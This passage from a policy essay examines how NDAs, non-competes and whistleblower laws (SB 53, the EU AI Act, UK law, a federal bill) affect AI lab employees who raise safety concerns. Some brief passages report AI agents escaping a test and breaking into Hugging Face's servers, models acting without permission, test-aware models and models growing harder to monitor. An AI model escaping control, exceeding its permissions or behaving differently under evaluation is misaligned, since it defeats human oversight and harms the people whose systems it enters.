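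Cheng and colleagues also found that after inspections in the states with new laws, injuries rose at the same companies' sites in other states. The companies may have moved safety staff and money to the sites under scrutiny, or moved dangerous work away from them. In either case, part of the improvement would have come from putting workers elsewhere at greater risk.

This finding casts doubt on a more favourable result. In *Non-Disclosure Agreement and the Market for Talent*, deHaan, Wang and colleagues (2026) found fewer injuries and safety violations in 13 states that restricted NDAs between 2018 and 2020. But they compared each company's sites in those states with its sites elsewhere. If injuries fell by 5% in the first group and rose by 5% in the second, the comparison would show an improvement of about 10%, even if the company as a whole had become no safer. They also counted injuries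 without dividing by hours worked, and hours fell too.

Violations rose in one paper and fell in the other. Both findings may be right if reports first exposed old problems and employers then fixed them, though neither paper establishes that order of events.

It is also hard to separate the effect of the contract changes from the effects of whatever else came with the laws. The three laws included protection against retaliatory firing, which Johnson, Schwab and Koval (2022) found improves safety in *Legal Protection Against Retaliatory Firing Improves Workplace Safety*. Publicity also matters. Heese and Leonelli (2025), in *The Effects of Regulators Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing*, found that an OSHA press release raised whistleblower tips by about 15% at nearby facilities in the same industry, without any change to contracts. In the Glassdoor draft, accounting for news coverage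 of NDAs reduced the estimated fall in ratings by a fifth. A state that changed only the wording of contracts, without protecting workers or attracting attention, would probably see a smaller effect than these studies report.

### Employers who hire around the law

Employers can respond to such a law by fixing problems or by not hiring people they expect to report them. Chen, Ma and Zhang (2026), in *Anti-Harassment Policy and the Startup Labor Market*, followed more than 50,000 venture-backed start-ups. After states weakened NDAs that covered sexual harassment, start-ups in those states hired about 8% fewer women a year than start-ups elsewhere. The drop was largest for junior women, who face the most harassment, and at small or mostly male companies.

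Chen and colleagues think these start-ups saw a higher legal risk in hiring women. If women had instead become less willing to join, one would expect the pay gap between men and women to have narrowed, but it didn't. The start-ups also promoted more women to management and lost more male managers, many of whom went on to worse jobs. So the laws seem to have pushed out some likely harassers while making it harder for young women to get hired.

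An AI lab could similarly avoid applicants with a record of public criticism. It could also tell fewer employees about a worrying test result. Neither reaction would show up in a count of complaints.

### Which results fit an AI lab

The basic finding that people with silence clauses hold back criticism probably applies to AI labs. It held even on an anonymous website, and labs are in the part of the economy where NDAs are most common. The leading labs also get a lot of press attention, like the companies where Holstead and colleagues found more news.

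It is less clear that laws like these would help with the risks in the "Right to Warn" letter, many of which were not yet regulated. If a lab may lawfully release a model after a week of hurried tests, a contract that forbids employees from criticising that decision doesn't hide unlawful conduct. OpenAI was still using its lifetime ban on criticism in early 2024, five years after California's law took effect. According to Holstead and colleagues, California had also extended its protection for reports of unlawful conduct to severance agreements in 2022.

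There is some evidence that workers also spoke more freely about lawful matters. In the Glassdoor draft, ratings also fell for pay, career opportunities and work-life balance, where most complaints involve nothing illegal. Some workers may have thought the laws protected more than they did, much as the recruiters in Cowgill and colleagues' experiment obeyed clauses that no court would enforce. Alternatively, workers angry about harassment may have rated their employers lower on everything. AI researchers can afford legal advice, so a misread statute seems less likely to lead them to criticise a lab.

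They are also easier to identify. Perhaps 2,000 people at a company can complain about its culture, but only ten may have seen a particular test result. If the company picks one suspect at random and that person loses $2 million, the expected loss for someone who speaks out is $1,000 in the first case and $200,000 in the second. A ban on retaliation lowers the risk, but a lab can still leave a suspected critic out of the next important project without giving a reason. This concern fits the finding that news increased only at companies with large workforces, although the Glassdoor draft found no clear difference between large and small firms.

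Outsiders would have more trouble checking a warning about AI than one about an unsafe machine or harassment. An OSHA inspector can see that a machine has no guard, and a reporter can ask other employees whether a manager harassed them. To check a claim that a model behaves well only because it recognises when it is being tested, a reporter would need the model, the test records and someone able to interpret them. Even the lab's own staff may disagree about what the results mean. Glassdoor ratings are useful partly because individual mistakes average out over many reviews, but a warning about an unreleased model may come from only one or two people.

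The fall in injuries is the result least likely to carry over to AI labs, because it depended on inspectors who could enter a site and enforce detailed safety rules. Statutes written for AI insiders may give them an official to report to, but the official would also need access to the model and a standard to judge it by. Without those, a narrower silence clause could lead insiders to report more problems, few of which would be fixed.

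The effect on recruitment may be weak as well. deHaan and colleagues found that employers filled vacancies about 2% faster after the laws (a little under a day), with no significant change for highly skilled jobs. They suggest that skilled workers already have other ways to learn about an employer. A senior AI researcher can usually ask a friend at the lab, so franker reviews would probably be more informative for a new graduate.

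The exemption for trade secrets matters much more in AI than it did in most of these studies. A worker can report harassment without mentioning any technology, but a researcher's best evidence that a model is dangerous may be an unpublished test that her lab regards as secret. In the published version of their paper, Holstead and colleagues advise companies to protect proprietary information without suppressing reports of misconduct, but at an AI lab the same document could contain proprietary information and report misconduct. Their finding that financial news didn't change is only slightly reassuring to a lab that fears leaks, because it covers subjects such as earnings and dividends, not training methods.

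## How the freedom to leave affects dissent inside a lab

An employee who objects to a decision inside her lab can lose her job even if she never signed a silence clause. Losing it would hurt less if she could work for a competing lab, so a ban on non-competes should make objecting safer. But a ban also makes leaving easier, and the people most likely to object may be the first to leave.

### Exit and voice

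Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) describes two ways people respond when they are unhappy with an organisation. They can leave, which the economist called exit, or try to change it from within, which he called voice. One of his examples was the Nigerian railway, which kept giving poor service even though lorries competed with it for freight. The customers who cared most about service switched to lorries, so the railway lost the people who would have complained loudest. The lost revenue didn't force it to improve either, because the state covered its losses.

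The freedom to leave can also strengthen dissent. A manager has more reason to listen to someone who might otherwise leave, and an employee with other job offers has less to fear from being fired.

A small model shows how the two effects conflict. Let r be the chance that objecting gets a researcher fired, J the value to her of staying in her job, and O the value of her best outside job. Her expected cost of objecting is

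r × (J − O)

Suppose an employee who objects has a 10% chance (r) of losing a job worth $3 million to her over the next few years (J). If her best outside job is worth $1 million, the expected cost of objecting is $200,000. If a rival lab offers her a job worth $2.8 million, the expected cost falls to $20,000.

Suppose she dislikes the lab's conduct so much that staying is worth only $2.5 million to her. She takes the rival's offer, while a colleague who doesn't mind the conduct stays. If the offer were worth $2.4 million, she would stay too, and objecting would cost her only $10,000. In this model, dissent is most likely when critics could get outside jobs nearly as good as their current ones. Non-competes make those outside jobs less valuable, which keeps some critics at the lab but gives them more to lose by speaking up.

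### Harassment complaints when jobs are scarce

Gordon Dahl and Matthew Knepper tested the first half of this argument in *Why Is Workplace Sexual Harassment Underreported?* (2021), which examines whether workers report less harassment when losing a job would hurt them more. Nobody can count unreported incidents directly, so they studied charges filed with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the US agency that enforces discrimination law, and the share it found to have merit. If fear of losing a job keeps people from reporting, those with weaker cases should stop filing first, and the share with merit should rise.

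Suppose workers file 60 charges in a normal year and 30 have merit. In a bad year they file 42, of which 27 have merit. The share with merit rises from 50% to 64%, even though workers file three fewer charges with merit.

Dahl and Knepper found that the share rose with unemployment. It also rose in North Carolina after the state cut its maximum weekly unemployment benefit from $535 to $350 in July 2013. The second result is more convincing, because a recession might also change how managers behave, whereas a benefit cut mainly makes being fired more costly.

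A well-paid AI researcher doesn't depend on unemployment benefits, but she too compares her job with what she would have if she lost it. Still, the result is hard to apply to her for two reasons. A worker who reports harassment is often trying to stop harm to herself, while a safety warning mostly benefits other people, so a smaller risk may be enough to keep a researcher quiet. Her outside offers may also get worse once she objects, if other labs don't want to hire a known critic. If that cut the rival's offer from $2.8 million to $2 million, her expected cost would rise from $20,000 to $100,000.

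### Thirty well-known whistleblowers

In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) examined what happened to people who spoke up. They drew 30 cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers published by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American group that supports whistleblowers. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and come from 15 industries.

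Half of these whistleblowers first reported the problem inside their organisation, but at least 83% made their last report to an outsider. At least 77% spoke up while they still worked there. In at least 40% of cases, the whistleblower had to overcome doubt that anyone would act.

Between 57% and 67% of the whistleblowers Beri and Baker studied suffered retaliation. Employers unjustly fired 20 to 30% of them. Whistleblowing harmed the careers of 43 to 57%, helped those of 17 to 30%, and made little difference to the rest. Beri and Baker give ranges because the facts are unclear in some cases.

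These figures probably overstate how often ordinary employees suffer retaliation, because retaliation helps make a case famous. Suppose 1,000 people report wrongdoing and 200 of them suffer retaliation. If 5% of those 200 become well known, along with 1% of the other 800, the famous cases will include ten people who suffered retaliation and eight who didn't. Retaliation would then appear in 56% of the famous cases but only 20% of all cases.

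The lists also leave out people whose reports had no effect and people too frightened to report. The lists probably also miss cases where a manager quietly fixed the problem, so they can't show how often internal complaints succeed. Beri and Baker acknowledge that their sample favours famous and successful cases, and note that other research also finds whistleblowers turning to outsiders over time. Even a random sample of 30 cases would have a margin of error of about 17 percentage points.

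They expect people in AI to have a lot to lose by speaking out, because careers are lucrative and the industry is fairly tight-knit. Foreign staff may have even more to lose. A researcher in the United States on an H-1B work visa generally has up to 60 days after losing her job to find a new sponsor, change her immigration status or leave the country. A leading researcher could probably find a sponsor in that time, but a junior one might not want to risk it. It is unknown how often this keeps people at AI labs quiet. Beri and Baker suggest offering foreign whistleblowers S visas, which the United States grants to people who help its law enforcement, though they have in mind partly people who report violations abroad.

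### Dismissals at OpenAI and xAI

In July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI asked METR to investigate. About a month after METR published its report, OpenAI fired three of its safety staff: Tomek Korbak, who had been METR's technical contact; Mikita Balesni, who had also worked on the investigation; and Jasmine Wang, a programme manager.

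OpenAI said the three safety researchers it fired had mishandled sensitive information and broken clear policies. It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct but gave no details (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", in a statement quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

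Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their own account in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. They wrote that the company was still developing its rules for the investigation while it was under way, and that Korbak had tried to follow them. Korbak said separately that OpenAI had told him, but not in writing, that it was firing him for how he communicated with METR. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models monitorable, meaning that people can read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. According to the letter, he removed sensitive details before sharing material and kept his managers informed.

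OpenAI had given Wang access to an executive's email for recruiting, and she said that its IT staff failed to remove the access when she asked. She opened a sensitive message by accident and, according to the letter, told the executive within minutes.

Outsiders can't tell which side is right. A company may have legal reasons not to publish details about former employees, and people who have just lost their jobs have reasons to leave out unflattering facts. But the dismissals could discourage dissent even if OpenAI's account is accurate, because colleagues have to judge their own risk without knowing what the three did wrong. Korbak and colleagues wrote that "everyone at OpenAI is left guessing where the line is".

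The letter said little about OpenAI's technology beyond the warning that its most advanced models were becoming harder to monitor. The three denied leaking that concern to the press. They asked OpenAI to keep Sam Altman's September promise to give outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. They also asked it to set out clearly how staff may work with such groups. OpenAI no longer employs the person METR dealt with on technical questions, and that loss is easier to identify than anything the company changed.

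The Wall Street Journal reported an earlier dispute of this kind in February. In January, OpenAI had dismissed a policy executive who opposed its plan to allow erotic content in ChatGPT. The company said it fired her for discriminating against a male colleague and that her departure was unrelated to concerns she had raised. She said the accusation was false.

A former xAI engineer has sued the company, alleging that it fired him after he repeatedly raised concerns about safety, bias and other risks in its chatbot Grok, according to Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings*. If the case goes far enough, he can demand xAI's records of why it dismissed him, which he couldn't do through a public letter.

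### Leaving one lab for another, then leaving both

Jacob Coxon spent three years training AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. When he resigned from Anthropic in early September 2026, he wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly". He thought OpenAI's staff hadn't grasped how much was at stake, while Anthropic's understood the danger but were caught in a race to be first.

Hirschman described a similar problem among competing firms. If every firm's product has the same defect, unhappy customers keep switching, and each firm gains about as many as it loses. No firm is under much pressure to improve, and the customers waste time switching when they could have been complaining. If Coxon is right that the race itself makes labs careless, a researcher who moves from one lab to another puts little pressure on either.

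*Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) reports that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, and that Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with him and promised a bill to pause AI development. The statements the press reported were about the companies' attitudes and the risk to human life, which he could describe without revealing a training method.

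Two people who stayed at Anthropic publicly backed the researcher who resigned. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science work, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10% (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*), and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are".

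So exit prompted people who hadn't left to speak up. Both men are senior and could probably find work elsewhere quickly, and the model predicts that people in that position risk little by objecting. Anthropic has also long presented itself as the lab most worried about AI, so agreeing that the danger is real may be safer there than attacking a particular product launch.

David Robinson left OpenAI a few weeks later. He had spent three and a half years there and written the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an essay for The Atlantic on 3 October, he argued that AI companies weren't "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI moved from launch to launch too fast. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) quotes him as writing that the company "has thrived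 by trial and error". OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

Robinson blamed the company's culture, not a missing rule. A new hire can take over writing safety reports, but she would need time to learn which launches the company had rushed and what it had left unfinished.

It isn't clear where Coxon and Robinson went next, and the effect of their departures depends partly on that. A researcher who joins an outside evaluator can still help check the labs, but if they leave the field, it loses their skills.

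### Two years of objections at Google DeepMind

Several people at Google DeepMind spent months pushing for change internally before they left. One of them, the safety researcher Alex Turner, resigned after Google signed a deal to supply AI to the Pentagon. Kanchwala's *'I Couldn't Stay In Good Conscience'* reports that he said the deal lacked safeguards against autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and that he had spent months urging stricter limits.

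Sofia Liguori, the engineer who defied her contract's ban on criticism in October 2026, had started objecting internally in August 2025. She wrote to her immediate colleagues about Project Nimbus, Google's cloud-computing contract with Israel, and asked to discuss it at a team meeting. Breese reports that a senior manager refused. Liguori then posted news articles in internal channels. She said the company deleted those containing the word "genocide" for breaking its rules on aggressive language.

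In April 2026 Liguori and more than 600 colleagues petitioned Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, against the Pentagon deal. Google signed the deal anyway, on terms that allow use for "any lawful government purpose". Liguori stopped work the next day, using sick leave and holiday, and formally resigned in October. Biddle quotes her farewell letter, in which she urged colleagues to "stay human".

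Most of what she criticised, including both contracts, was already public, so she had little need to disclose secrets. Andreas Kirsch, who resigned the same month, told the BBC that Google seemed to have no right to veto how the Pentagon used its AI (quoted in Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military*, 2026). Google replied that it reviews such contracts through a consistent process and prohibits retaliation.

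Within weeks of the two resignations, Google promised not to hold former UK staff to its ban on criticism. The resignations probably helped, but so did press coverage and protests by remaining staff. Google also gave up very little. There is no sign that the promise changed the Pentagon contract, which the people who resigned had objected to.

### Signing together

A letter with many signatures lets people object without leaving and makes it harder to punish any one of them. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which called for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development. Korbak and colleagues put the number of signatories from OpenAI at 394. If OpenAI had punished three of them at random, each would have faced a risk of about 0.8%, compared with 30% if only ten had signed. The current OpenAI employees who signed the much smaller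 "Right to Warn" letter all did so anonymously.

Wang's former colleagues credit her with coining the term "pacing", which connects her to the letter, but that isn't evidence that OpenAI fired her over it. None of the three has given the letter as the reason, and hundreds of other people at the company signed it too.

Asking for coordinated tools is also less confrontational than asking an employer to give up a contract. An employee can believe that her own lab is behaving as well as it can in a race and still want someone to slow the race for everybody. That may help explain why so many people signed. It also means the number of signatures is weak evidence of how many employees would oppose a specific decision by their own employer.

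Nolan reports that, partly in response to growing staff concern, OpenAI and Anthropic took steps to pause training while they investigated cases in which their models had acted without permission. Huamani describes narrower pauses that covered some evaluations. The incidents alone would have given both companies good reason to pause, so it is hard to say how much the letter influenced them. OpenAI began training a much more powerful model on 28 August, a month after the letter appeared.

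The petition at Google showed that large numbers don't guarantee influence. Some of DeepMind's London staff now want a more formal voice. Steinhorn (2026) reports in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* that a union will negotiate for 1,200 employees there if it wins a forthcoming vote. Its supporters want a right to refuse work on ethical grounds, especially work on automated killing. Such a right would let an employee refuse work she objects to without having to resign, but it wouldn't by itself stop Google from giving the work to someone else.

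### What an employer loses when critics leave

A departure puts pressure on an employer only if the person is hard to replace or the publicity is damaging. A current DeepMind employee told the BBC that many people motivated by the company's original mission could leave, but that early-career workers could replace them. Hirschman noted that a badly run monopoly may even be glad to lose its most demanding customers. A lab could likewise be glad to lose a persistent critic, although it also needs the work that safety researchers do.

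Gradual departures can change a team without changing its size. In a hypothetical lab, the safety team has 100 researchers, 20 of whom would object to a rushed release. Each year 25% of the objectors and 5% of the others leave, and the lab replaces everyone who goes. If one in ten new hires would object, only about ten objectors remain after three years. The lab could then truthfully say that its safety team was as large as ever, even though the team would be much less likely to resist a rushed release.

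The 2026 cases are consistent with this concern but don't prove it. OpenAI and DeepMind lost people who had argued for stricter safeguards, but nobody has published counts of staff objections before and after those departures. New hires might be just as critical, and a resignation can embolden those who remain, as Coxon's seems to have done. Employers can also weaken internal critics without anyone leaving. Google moved its 90-person AI responsibility team from DeepMind to its global affairs division, which raised fears about the team's independence and access to technical work, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*.

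Some evidence suggests that departures lead employers to change their behavior, but it concerns fairly small changes. OpenAI stopped threatening departing employees' vested equity in 2024, after Daniel Kokotajlo and others left and the press reported on its exit papers. Google relaxed its position on criticism by former staff. Both changes made it easier for the next person to leave and speak, but neither required the company to delay a model or give up revenue.

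Employees who stay and object may also have little influence. Hirschman wrote about officials who opposed the Vietnam War from inside President Johnson's administration. Their colleagues came to expect their objections and could discount them in advance, and the officials rarely used their strongest threat, which was to resign publicly. An AI lab could similarly hear its safety team's objections before every launch and still launch on schedule. To find out whether this happens, an independent board or auditor would need to record which objections staff raised, whether the lab changed its plans, and whether the objectors still worked there a year later.

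## Laws that override silence clauses

An employee whose lab doesn't act on her objections may want to raise them outside it. She is still bound by her NDA, and perhaps by a promise never to criticise the company, but courts won't enforce either against a protected disclosure. Whether her report is protected depends on where she works, what her job is, what she reports and whom she tells.

Suppose an employee at a lab in San Francisco tests a new model, and her results suggest that it could help a novice make a dangerous virus. Her managers read the results, add a filter she thinks users could easily get around, and decide to release the model. No American law forbids the release.

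### Two federal laws that need a violation

The best-known federal rule against silence clauses is Rule 21F-17, adopted in 2011 by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets. It forbids anyone to stop or hinder a person from telling SEC staff about a possible breach of securities law, for example by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The wording of an agreement can break the rule even if the company never stopped anyone from reporting. In 2023 the investment firm D. E. Shaw paid $10 million over agreements that barred staff from disclosing confidential information to outsiders and made no exception for the SEC. The rule also applies to privately held companies.

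In July 2024 whistleblowers wrote to the SEC's chair accusing OpenAI of breaking this rule, The Washington Post reported. They alleged that OpenAI's agreements banned criticism without an exception for reports to the SEC, required staff to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and made them give up SEC whistleblower rewards. They asked the SEC to collect OpenAI's agreements and fine the company for each unlawful one. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected such reports and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its exit papers. No SEC enforcement action over the complaint has become public.

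The SEC's rule gives the tester in San Francisco little protection, because releasing a dangerous model doesn't in itself break securities law. She would have a violation to report only if the lab had misled its investors, perhaps by telling them that outside experts had found the model safe.

The other federal law, the Defend Trade Secrets Act, protects some disclosures of trade secrets. Under 18 U.S.C. 1833(b), a person can give a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer without liability under trade-secret law, if she does so solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity also covers contractors and documents filed in court under seal. An employer that doesn't include notice of the immunity in a confidentiality agreement can't recover extra damages or legal fees under the act from that worker. But the immunity doesn't stop the lab from firing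 her, and she can't use it here because she doesn't suspect a violation.

### California's exception for catastrophic risks

California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, has the same limit. It protects an employee only when she tells a public agency or her manager about something she reasonably believes to be illegal. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, a commentary from a legal research institute, notes that New York's equivalent also covers contractors and protects reports of a substantial danger to public health or safety, even if the employer has broken no law.

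California partly filled this gap for AI with SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It applies to frontier developers, companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. *California § 1107.1* (Counsel Stack, 2025) bars them from using a contract to stop a "covered employee" from reporting a specific and substantial danger that results from a catastrophic risk. The employee may report it to the state attorney general, a federal authority, their manager, or another covered employee with the authority to investigate.

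A covered employee is someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The tester almost certainly qualifies, but a colleague who trained the model and saw the same results might not. LawAI thinks a court may have to decide whom the term covers. Contractors don't qualify, because legislators removed them from the bill in late amendments, according to an analysis for the California Assembly.

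The danger must also be a catastrophic risk, meaning that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The model must contribute by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping control. The tester's virus meets this definition, but a cyberattack that criminals directed with a model's help would not, however much damage it caused.

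She may still struggle to tell whether her concern meets the standard. Suppose she thinks there is a 1% chance that the model will contribute to an outbreak that kills 5,000 people. The expected number of deaths is 50, but SB 53 requires a "foreseeable and material" risk, and no court has yet ruled whether a 1% chance is enough. LawAI worries that this uncertainty will deter people from reporting.

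If the lab fires her, she only has to show that her report probably contributed to the decision. The lab must then prove, by the much stricter standard of clear and convincing evidence, that it would have fired her anyway. A court can order temporary relief while the case continues and, if she wins, can make the lab pay her legal fees. But the public penalty for retaliation is only $10,000 per violation, or 0.002% of the $500 million in yearly revenue that SB 53 sets as the threshold for a large developer.

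SB 53 also requires developers to notify covered employees of their rights, either with a permanent workplace notice or in writing every year. These notices could matter as much as the remedies. The employer's reminder made people more cautious in Cowgill and colleagues' recruiter experiment, so a yearly reminder that they may report dangers could make employees less afraid of silence clauses.

### The same concern in Dublin and London

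If the lab's tester worked in Dublin, the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive would apply through Irish law. It protects people who report breaches of EU law in certain areas. Since 2 August 2026, Article 87 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, has extended this protection to people who report breaches of that act.

The directive covers former staff, job applicants and contractors as well as employees, and it also protects colleagues and relatives who might suffer retaliation. A worker can report directly to a public authority. She isn't liable for breaking an NDA or revealing a trade secret if she had reasonable grounds to think the disclosure was necessary to expose a breach of the law, and no contract can waive these rights. If her employer then punishes her, the employer has to prove that it had another reason.

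A release that is lawful in California may be unlawful in the EU. The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and mitigate systemic risks, so a tester can argue that a weak filter breaches that duty. The EU Whistleblower Directive also protects reports of conduct that defeats the purpose of EU rules without strictly breaking them. Irish law goes further and protects reports that someone's health or safety is in danger, whether or not anyone has broken the law.

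The European Commission's AI Office has a channel for reports about AI developers. An employee in San Francisco could use it too, but EU law probably couldn't protect her from being fired.

British law protects workers who report a lawful but dangerous release better than American federal law or SB 53 does. Under the Employment Rights Act 1996, a worker can report information that she reasonably believes tends to show a danger to any individual's health or safety, if she also reasonably believes the report is in the public interest. She doesn't have to show that the lab broke the law or that 50 people are at risk. Section 43J voids any part of an agreement with her employer that would stop her from making such a report. If the lab dismisses her for making it, compensation has no upper limit.

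The law makes it easiest for a worker to report to her employer or a lawyer. To report to a member of Parliament or a regulator on an official list, she must also reasonably believe that the information is substantially true. Speaking to a journalist is harder. She can't do it for personal gain, the disclosure must be reasonable in the circumstances, and she normally needs a further reason, such as having already told her employer.

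Section 43J therefore partly overrides Google DeepMind's lifetime ban on criticism. A DeepMind tester in London can give an MP evidence that a model is dangerous, whatever her contract says. But a protected disclosure has to contain information, and merely calling Google reckless probably wouldn't be specific enough. The law also might not protect someone who criticised a military contract.

### When the lab breaks its own framework

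California's SB 53 now requires a large frontier developer to follow its own published safety framework. If the lab's framework promised that outside experts would test the filter before release, and the lab skipped that test, it has violated the law.

| Law | A lawful release she thinks is dangerous | A release that breaks the lab's framework |
|---|---|---|
| SEC Rule 21F-17 | Only if the lab may have misled investors | Only if the lab may have misled investors |
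| Federal trade-secret immunity | No | Yes, for a confidential report to an official or lawyer |
| California's general law | No | Yes, for any employee |
| SB 53's own protection | Safety staff only, for catastrophic risks | Safety staff, for any breach of SB 53's AI rules |
| EU directive and AI Act | If the release may breach the AI Act | Same test, but the broken promise is evidence |
| UK Employment Rights Act | Yes, if it endangers someone's health or safety | Yes, with the breach as a possible second ground |

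The change most helps the colleague who trained the model. He may not be a covered employee, but California's general law lets any employee report a violation. He now needs only reasonable cause to believe the lab skipped the test, and no longer has to estimate how many people the model could kill. Trade-secret immunity now applies too, so he can give the attorney general the unpublished test plan in confidence.

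Officials can also do more with this report. According to LawAI, the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when a company has broken no law, but can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a breach of SB 53's rules for developers. An investigator doesn't need to judge how dangerous the model is to establish whether the experts ran their test.

No British statute requires labs to follow their safety frameworks, but the Employment Rights Act covers reports of failures to comply with a legal obligation, even one under another country's law. A tester in London could therefore report under the Act that her employer had broken Californian law.

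How much this helps depends on what the lab promises in its framework. If the lab had written only that it "may" consult outside experts, skipping the test would not breach the framework. Stelling and colleagues found that labs leave many precautions out of their frameworks. SB 53 may even encourage labs to promise less, since employees can report a lab for breaking a specific commitment. The law limits this a little by requiring developers to publish a justification when they materially change their frameworks.

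### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), a bill in the U.S. Congress, would protect people who report some dangers even when no law has been broken. Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced it in May of that year. It would cover current and former employees and contractors, who could report to a regulator, the attorney general, any member of Congress, or someone inside the company with the authority to act.

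The bill protects reports of an "AI security vulnerability" or an "AI violation". The first is a security lapse that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire state-of-the-art AI technology. The second is either a breach of federal law connected with AI or a "failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. Luskin's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* describes the standard as good faith, but the bill requires a reasonable belief, which is more demanding.

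A worker who suffered retaliation would complain to the secretary of labor, and could go to federal court if the secretary made no final decision within 180 days. If she won, she would get her job back with the same seniority, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes her legal costs. No contract could waive these rights or force her into arbitration first.

The bill has support but has made little progress. Twenty-two groups wrote to the chairman of the Senate committee responsible to support it, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. Legisletter's *S. 1792*, updated in June 2026, lists no action since the bill was referred to that committee on the day Grassley introduced it. If Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

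Two non-profit groups proposed changes to the bill in July 2026: the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), which supports insiders at AI companies, and the Center for AI Risk Management and Alignment (CARMA), a think tank. In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026), they support the bill but want to delete the words "failure to appropriately respond". In the San Francisco case, the lab did respond, by adding a filter. With those words in the bill, the tester would have to show both that the danger was real and that the filter was inadequate, while the lab could cite almost any precaution in its defence.

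They also want the bill to cover breaches of state AI law. As written, the skipped test would count as a violation only if skipping it also broke federal law or was a failure to respond to a substantial danger. The omission seems odd, since California has the most detailed rules about safety frameworks.

The proposal by Gitau and colleagues would also protect outside evaluators, because it covers anyone a lab has given access to a non-public system under a written agreement. A researcher at an organisation such as METR may discover that a lab has reported only its favourable test results, but neither SB 53 nor the federal bill clearly protects her from retaliation by the lab, because she doesn't work for it.

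One of their proposals would let the Department of Labor fine a company up to 1% of its worldwide revenue, or $50 million for a company with $5 billion in annual revenue. Another would make the bill's double back pay explicitly include equity. Engineers at Anthropic report median pay of about $557,000, roughly half of it in equity. If one of them won her case after a year without work, doubling only her salary would give her about $557,000, no more than she would have earned by staying. Doubling the equity as well would give her about $1.1 million.

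The proposal would count withdrawing a foreign employee's visa petition as retaliation. An employee at risk of losing her status could get permission to stay and work for up to two years, or longer if her case was still open. That would be much better than the 60 days she may now have to find another sponsor. But it would also take some power over immigration away from officials, which could make the bill harder to pass.

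Gitau and colleagues' most relevant proposal on silence clauses, which borrows from the SEC's rule, would make it unlawful even to impose or maintain a clause that staff could reasonably read as banning protected reports. The bill would stop an employer from enforcing an NDA after a protected report, but a worker who believed the NDA forbade reporting would never make one.

The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a House discussion draft, has one section on retaliation against AI whistleblowers and another on the "federalization" of state laws about developing AI models. If Congress replaced SB 53's framework rules, employees would keep their current protection for reporting broken promises only if federal law placed an equivalent duty on AI companies.

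### Britain's plan for NDAs

On 24 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, announced new limits on NDAs. From January, NDAs will no longer be able to stop victims of crime from speaking to anyone, including the media. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *Prime Minister calls time on abusers hiding in plain sight* (2026), new NDAs between workers and employers will also be void where they would stop someone from speaking about harassment they have experienced or seen at work. Next year the government will set out further steps on harassment outside ordinary employment, such as harassment of freelancers.

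The Liberal Democrat MP Layla Moran, who had raised the issue in Parliament a week earlier, welcomed the speed of the announcement. But in *NDAs must never be used to silence victims*, Moran (2026) cautioned that making a commitment is different from carrying it out, and argued that the law should protect everyone.

The plan wouldn't cover the tester's concern, since a risky release is neither a crime against her nor harassment. Two days later, Sarah Wynn-Williams, the former Facebook executive whom Meta stopped from promoting her memoir, called for the plan to go further in the annual Orwell Lecture. She said "the people who know are on the inside" and wanted the change to apply to existing agreements and to help AI insiders, according to Bot Mutiny's *Meta Whistleblower Sarah Wynn-Williams Urges Burnham to Make UK NDA Ban Retrospective* (2026).

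Her own case shows how much the audience matters. In April 2025 she testified about Meta to a US Senate subcommittee, yet she couldn't discuss the book in public. Fortune reported in June 2026 that she had sued to overturn the restrictions, arguing that she signed her severance agreement under duress. Meta says the book contains false claims and calls the lawsuit a ploy to sell more copies. In her lecture she described such disputes as "one person against a building full of lawyers", a phrase quoted in Political Quarterly's *The Modern Memory Hole*.

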